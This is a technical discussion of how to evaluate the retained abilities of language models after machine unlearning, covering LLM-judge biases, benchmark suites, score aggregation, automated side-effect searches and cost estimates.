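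The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Averaging the two results cancels a constant preference for one position. A stricter rule counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and treats everything else as a tie. Singh and colleagues' main experiment needs about 3,000 verdicts per model on forgetting, 700 on retained knowledge and 300 for the win rate. Repeating the win-rate comparisons in reverse order would add about 8% to the number of requests, although these comparisons involve longer texts.

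Position bias probably doesn't fully explain the 21 high win rates. In the same paper, all eight unlearned versions of Phi-3 Mini scored below 0.5, and a constant preference for the unlearned model's position should have raised those win rates too. The 25 comparisons also aren't independent, since they all involve the same original model. If that model happened to answer some prompts badly, every unlearned version would benefit.

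Comparing the original model with itself would help separate these explanations. The evaluator generates two sets of answers from the original model with different random seeds, then treats one set as if it came from an unlearned model. A win rate clearly different from 0.5 would reveal a bias in the procedure. Repeating this with several seeds would also show how much win rates vary when the model hasn't changed. If the original model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the evaluator can show the judge two copies of that answer and count any verdict other than a tie as an error.

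Length is a more difficult problem because it is partly a legitimate measure of quality. Singh and colleagues' prompt explicitly asks about the level of detail, so a model that becomes terse should lose points. But a judge may also reward padding. Evaluators can estimate the effect by fitting

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a+b\,\Delta)$$

to the comparisons that don't end in a tie, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the unlearned and original answers. The value $\sigma(a)$ is then the expected win rate for answers of equal length. This adjusted figure should appear alongside the ordinary one and not replace it. If unlearning has reduced a model's answers to three or four words, the adjustment could remove the very damage that the test should detect.

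Length doesn't seem to explain the high win rates either. On the largest of the three forget sets, the eight models with win rates above 0.5 had repetition scores at most 16 points higher than the original model's. Given how the repetition score grows with length, a 16-point increase would correspond to answers about 12% longer if nothing else changed.

A judge may also prefer text in its own style. Liao and colleagues had a particular reason to check this, because DeepSeek-reasoner both wrote the examples for training TRU and graded the results. They repeated the experiment with examples from two other models and added a second judge. These are the average retention grades:

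| Model that wrote the training examples | DeepSeek-reasoner as judge | Qwen3-plus as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 5.47 | 5.21 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-plus | 5.40 | 5.18 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 4.75 | 4.50 | 0.25 |

DeepSeek gave the higher score in every row. If each judge strongly favoured its own style, the gap between their scores would be much larger in the first row than in the second, but the two gaps differ by only 0.04. This is good evidence against a large bias of that kind, though it comes from one forget set and one unlearning method. It doesn't show whether both judges favour TRU's style over that of competing methods.

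Finally, changing the judge or its prompt could change the grades. When Singh and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with version 3.1, forget-set accuracy rose by one point for both the original model and RMU. Two other wordings of the judge's prompt made no difference. Correctness verdicts therefore seem stable, but the test didn't include win rates, where the judge has more room for interpretation.

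Even a fixed version of a judge model doesn't always give the same result. *Learning What to Forget* notes that GPT-5.4-mini can return different outputs for the same input, even with a fixed seed and at temperature zero (the setting meant to remove randomness). The researchers saw only minor changes when they regraded some answers. They graded each answer once, partly because a full evaluation cost about $180 in judge fees. Saving the models' answers along with the verdicts lets later researchers regrade the answers with a new judge. They should regrade both models' answers; otherwise, a change of judge could look like an effect of unlearning.

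## What should a capability suite for unlearned models contain?

Researchers combine several tests to measure what an unlearned model can still do, but some combinations require the model to write much more than others. The table compares the main ones, including OpenUnlearning, a software platform that brings together methods and metrics from several benchmarks and stress-tests the metrics. According to Fan and colleagues, the study that introduced OpenUnlearning concentrates on the TOFU benchmark.

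| Suite | Scored from options or given answers | Scored from text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | WMDP questions, MMLU | MT-Bench, in the original paper |
| TOFU | Likelihood of given answers | Short answers about invented authors |
| MUSE | None | Answers about news and books, continuations of passages |
| RWKU | MMLU, TruthfulQA | Answers about famous people, Big-Bench-Hard, TriviaQA, repetition in everyday answers |
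| OpenUnlearning | Depends on the benchmark, mainly TOFU | Depends on the benchmark, mainly TOFU |
| Fan and colleagues | WMDP questions, MMLU, MathQA, TruthfulQA | Answers to WMDP questions, IFEval, GSM8K |
| Singh and colleagues | MMLU | Short factual answers, repetition and win rate on everyday instructions |

TOFU and MUSE make the model write, but mostly about their own material, and they rely heavily on word overlap to score the result. RWKU covers the most abilities, but its only check on everyday writing is a repetition score. Only MT-Bench continues a conversation past the first reply. It also includes some programming questions, but a judge model grades the answers. None of the listed tests runs the model's programs to check that they work.

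### The parts of a better suite

The last column separates parts that have already exposed damage in unlearned models from parts that rest on inference.

| Part | Damage it catches | Support |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with option mass | Lost knowledge, suppressed answer letters | Published for accuracy; option mass measured only on forget-set questions |
| Collapse check | Loops, empty or garbled answers | Published |
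| Short factual answers without options | Lost recall, needless refusals | Published |
| Instruction following | Ignored requests | Published |
| Multi-step maths | Errors that build up during the working | Published |
| Code | Small errors that stop a program from running | Inferred |
| Long writing | Text that breaks down late | Published for reasoning traces, otherwise inferred |
| Conversation | Replies that get worse over several turns | Limited to MT-Bench |
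| Forget-adjacent prompts | Junk or refusals set off by a harmless mention | Published |
| Sampled decoding | Occasional junk that greedy decoding skips | Inferred |

The suite should include a collapse check, a quick look at the text each saved checkpoint generates, because a method that works well on one forget set can fail badly on another. JensUn kept its win rate near 0.5 in Singh and colleagues' experiments. But when *Learning What to Forget* used it to remove invented authors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the win rate fell to 0.11 and the repetitiveness score fell from 546 to 236, while the MMLU score fell only from 66.6% to 65.3%.

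The evaluator can check text generation without a judge by having the model answer 100 everyday prompts, counting the empty, very short and looping answers, and using an undamaged model's perplexity to flag garbled ones. If 3% of a model's answers are broken, 100 answers will include at least one broken answer about 95% of the time.

The suite should include questions that require short factual answers about events close to the forgotten ones. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, NPO lowered accuracy on 100 new questions of this kind from 60.1% to 44.8%, but lowered the model's MMLU score by only 2 points. The questions have to be new because training on the retain questions can raise the score on those questions alone.

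The suite's tests should also come in more than one format. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) trained models to refuse questions about famous people. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% for plain questions and 34% for fill-in-the-blank questions, but by only 5% for multiple choice. These results concern forgotten facts, but they suggest a risk for retained ones too. If a model starts refusing harmless questions, its MMLU score may barely change. Their benchmark uses four question formats, but it measures the probability of a given answer, so it doesn't test writing.

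The suite should include IFEval for instruction following and GSM8K for maths. Both have exposed damage that multiple-choice scores missed, and a program can grade the answers. Code can be graded just as objectively by running tests on it, but the evidence for including it is thinner, because Tang and Khanna's programming tests only compared two unlearned models with each other. Code tests matter most when the forget set is about cybersecurity, because ordinary programming is close to that subject.

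**The suite should include long writing and conversation.** Singh and colleagues cap answers at 50 tokens in their main factual tests and use only single-turn questions, so those tests can't show whether a model would break down on the second page or in the fifth reply. In a conversation, each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Evaluators should grade the last reply separately, since an average over all the turns could hide a late failure.

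The suite should include forget-adjacent prompts, which are harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject. Each question should also appear without the mention, so that the difference between the two scores measures the mention's effect.

**Decoding.** If junk tokens have a combined probability of 1% at every step, greedy decoding never picks one as long as a sensible token is more likely. Sampling from the model's full distribution picks at least one in about 95% of 300-token answers, so users of a chatbot that samples this way would see junk that a greedy test misses. Nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, could remove most of that junk, so the evaluator should use the settings planned for release. The suite should also include greedy decoding because it tends to expose repetitive loops.

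### What to compare the model with

Each score should be compared with the original model's score, using the same prompts, decoding and grading. For TOFU and MUSE, either of two models could count as the original, because both benchmarks first train a model on the material it will later have to forget. Fan and colleagues found that this training alone caused a substantial drop in IFEval accuracy. An unlearned model could therefore match the trained model it started from and still be much worse than the model its developers downloaded. Reporting comparisons with both models would show how much damage came from each stage.

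A copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data would help explain any damage. The simplest version uses the same retain set, learning rate and number of steps, but leaves out the forget loss. If this copy also starts giving three-word answers, the retain training is causing them and weakening the forget loss won't help. The case for this control is inferred from earlier results, such as GradDiff's low win rate even when almost all the weight was on the retain loss.

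Scores also vary between training runs. GradDiff's MMLU score had a standard deviation of 7 points across ten seeds in the *RA²* experiments. *Learning What to Forget* ran each final evaluation only once because of the cost, which is common but makes small differences between methods hard to interpret. Three runs per method would at least reveal large variation.

### Choosing settings

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best balance between forgetting and utility. If MMLU is the only measure of utility, this process can favour models with hidden damage. These results come from Singh and colleagues' search over retain weights on the historical facts:

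| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Retain weight | Forget-set accuracy | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 76% | 59.6% | 0.50 |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 8% | 59.6% | 0.31 |
| GradDiff | 0.95 | 16% | 60.3% | 0.29 |
| JensUn | 1.0 | 1% | 58.2% | 0.50 |
| JensUn | 2.0 | 2% | 59.5% | 0.50 |

Suppose a developer picks the model from that search with the highest MMLU score among those with forget-set accuracy below 20%. That model is GradDiff with a weight of 0.95, which scores above the original model on MMLU but has a win rate of 0.29. With a limit of 10%, GradDiff still has the highest MMLU score, but only by a meaningless 0.1 points over a JensUn model that forgets more and generates much better text.

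Using generated text doesn't solve the problem if the text is too narrow. *Learning What to Forget* tuned its methods on TOFU with extraction strength, which measures how much of a reference answer the model can complete by itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{k^*}{T}$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs in order to write the rest exactly. The tuning rewarded a high average on the retain set and a low one on the forget set. Everyday writing played no part in it, which may be why the tuned JensUn model collapsed.

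This score can also be a misleading measure of forgetting. On a 1-billion-parameter model, a method called FUNDIAL scored 0.712 and the paper's own method, ATWU, scored 0.717. But based on a judge's grades for answers to reworded questions, FUNDIAL had removed 41% of the targeted knowledge and ATWU had removed 84%.

A practical approach is to reject every version that fails the collapse check, then compare the rest on MMLU, short factual answers and a small win-rate test. The final evaluation should use different prompts, because the chosen version may have done well on the first set partly by luck. Each method also needs a similar amount of tuning. When RMU was tuned thoroughly, it outperformed several newer methods on TOFU, contrary to earlier reports.

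### Reading MMLU in one direction

*Learning What to Forget* treats MMLU as a warning signal, not a target. Unlearning can erode general knowledge unnoticed, and a lower MMLU score is evidence of this. A score at or above the original model's suggests only that the kind of ability MMLU tests has survived. The paper doesn't penalise gains in either MMLU score or win rate.

The suite counts a loss as material if MMLU drops by more than 2 points, the repetitiveness score falls more than 5% below the original model's, or the win rate is below 0.45. When eight methods removed ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, none lost more than 2.0 points on MMLU or 5% on repetitiveness, but five had win rates below 0.45. Some of those five win rates are close enough to 0.45 that the shortfall could be noise, though NPO's 0.335 is hard to explain that way. Readers who saw only the MMLU scores would have had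 little reason to suspect any of the methods.

A steady multiple-choice score is weak evidence that the model still writes well. A large drop is stronger evidence of damage, but the evaluator should check whether the model has just started to favour one answer letter.

### Combining the scores

A single overall score can hide a collapse. SimNPO's results on the historical facts show how much depends on the formula:

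| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Original | SimNPO | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.6% | 57.7% | 0.97 |
| Repetitiveness score | 637 | 101 | 0.16 |
| Win rate | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The arithmetic mean of the three shares is 0.44, the harmonic mean is 0.24 and the minimum is 0.16. If the evaluator adds three more multiple-choice tests and the model also keeps 97% of its score on each, the arithmetic mean rises to 0.71 and the harmonic mean to 0.39, even though the model writes no better. The minimum stays at 0.16.

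Scores that mix forgetting with utility can also count broken text as successful forgetting. *Learning What to Forget* subtracts the share of retained knowledge lost from the share of targeted knowledge removed. The collapsed JensUn model gets 88.3 out of 100 on this measure, the second-highest score on TOFU. The paper prints the model's repetitiveness score and win rate in red beside that figure, so a careful reader can see the damage. Fan and colleagues average each method's rank on four measures, two of which assess forgetting. SimNPO has the best average rank of the divergence-driven methods, a family that did badly on written answers.

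The minimum can also mislead, because with ten tests an undamaged model will probably score slightly below the original on at least one by chance. If each share has an average of 1 and an independent random error of 0.05, the smallest of the ten will average about 0.92. It is safer to set a limit for each part in advance, check that the harmless fine-tuned copy passes, and report every score.

### Searching for damage nobody listed

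A fixed suite finds only the kinds of damage its designers thought of. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe a way to search more openly:

1. Both models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ.
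3. A cheaper model reads this description and new answers from the same group, one at a time. It rates how well each answer fits the description of the original model, without knowing which model wrote it.
4. The description counts as validated if the ratings separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The correction aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the validated descriptions.

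They applied the method to a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned Harry Potter. None of the 135 descriptions from prompts about personality and values passed, and on average fewer than 1 of the 15 from TruthfulQA did. But about 10 of 50 passed when the prompts asked the model to finish sentences from Wikipedia. The unlearned model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong roles.

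The differences were small. For a typical validated description, a rater given one answer from each model would put them in the right order about 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. The result also depended on the rater. About 10 descriptions passed across all three prompt sets with Qwen3, but only about 2 with GPT-5 nano and about 1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The finding is therefore a lead to follow up with a targeted test.

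The method's results on knowledge editing are stronger evidence for using it. After researchers changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B, a test based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change in the model's expressed attitudes. But the search of its written answers found that they often drifted into unrelated material about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One edit had inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania, as an answer. As with MMLU, the one-token test missed a change that was visible in the text.

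The search covers typical answers of at most 112 tokens to single prompts, so it can miss rare failures and damage that appears late in a text. It also depends on the choice of prompts, so an evaluator who wants to find damage on topics close to the forgotten subject has to include prompts about those topics.

*REVIVING YOUR MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for side effects inside the network instead. Its method, MNEME, runs the original and altered models on the same 200 million tokens of general text and records their activations at one layer. A second, smaller network learns to rebuild both sets of activations from a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, using only about 100 at a time. MNEME then compares how strongly each feature contributes to the two reconstructions to find the features that unlearning weakened or strengthened. A language model describes the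 text that activates each feature and assigns the feature to a subject.

After three models had unlearned WMDP material with RMU, MNEME identified the affected MMLU subjects with 92% to 98% accuracy, compared with 47% for random guessing. These figures need some caution because the paper's results from another experiment, on MMLU-Pro subjects, seem inconsistent. Random guessing had a precision of 100% in that experiment, which would be likely only if nearly every subject counted as affected, but MNEME's accuracy of 92.2% and recall of 63% would require that at most about a fifth of subjects were affected.

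MNEME's main limitation for finding hidden damage to writing is that the unlearning experiment checks its predictions against MMLU results. The experiment therefore shows whether MNEME can predict losses on MMLU, not whether it can find losses that MMLU misses. The models also only read existing text, so a fault that appears when a model continues its own output might not show up in the activations. MNEME could still suggest which subjects need more questions with written answers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators may not have.

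### What the suite would cost

The small suite below is for each serious candidate model, and the full suite is for a model that developers plan to release or describe in a paper. The sizes are suggestions.

| Part | Tokens per answer | Small suite: answers | Full suite: answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | 300 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Short factual questions | 50 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 300 | 300 | 1,319 |
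| Forget-adjacent questions | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 400 | | 541 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 400 | | 164 |
| Long writing | 1,000 | | 200 |
| Conversations, 100 with four replies each | 300 | | 400 |
| **Total tokens written** | | **225,000** | **1.5 million** |

Both suites also include MMLU, which needs 14,042 predictions but doesn't require the model to generate text. The first 100 everyday instructions can serve as the collapse check, which uses about 30,000 tokens per checkpoint.

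If an 8-billion-parameter model generates 1,000 tokens per second across many prompts at once, the small suite takes about four minutes. The full suite is best run on five models: the original, the harmless fine-tuned copy and three unlearned versions with different seeds. With one greedy and one sampled answer to each prompt, the full suite generates about 15 million tokens, which takes a little over four hours at that speed.

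Judging every pairwise comparison in both orders brings the number of judge requests to about 1,100 for the small suite and 51,000 for the full one. If each request uses 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, then at the prices that Pope and colleagues list, the small suite costs about $0.30 with their cheaper model and $4 with GPT-5. The full suite costs about $13 with the cheaper model and $170 with GPT-5. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

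An open-ended search adds little in fees but a lot of computing time. Pope and colleagues spent about $0.09 per description on the unlearned model, or roughly $19 for all 200. But they generated between 16,000 and 82,000 texts for each set of prompts, or up to 9 million tokens per set. Three large sets could therefore require generating more text than the full suite does on all five models.
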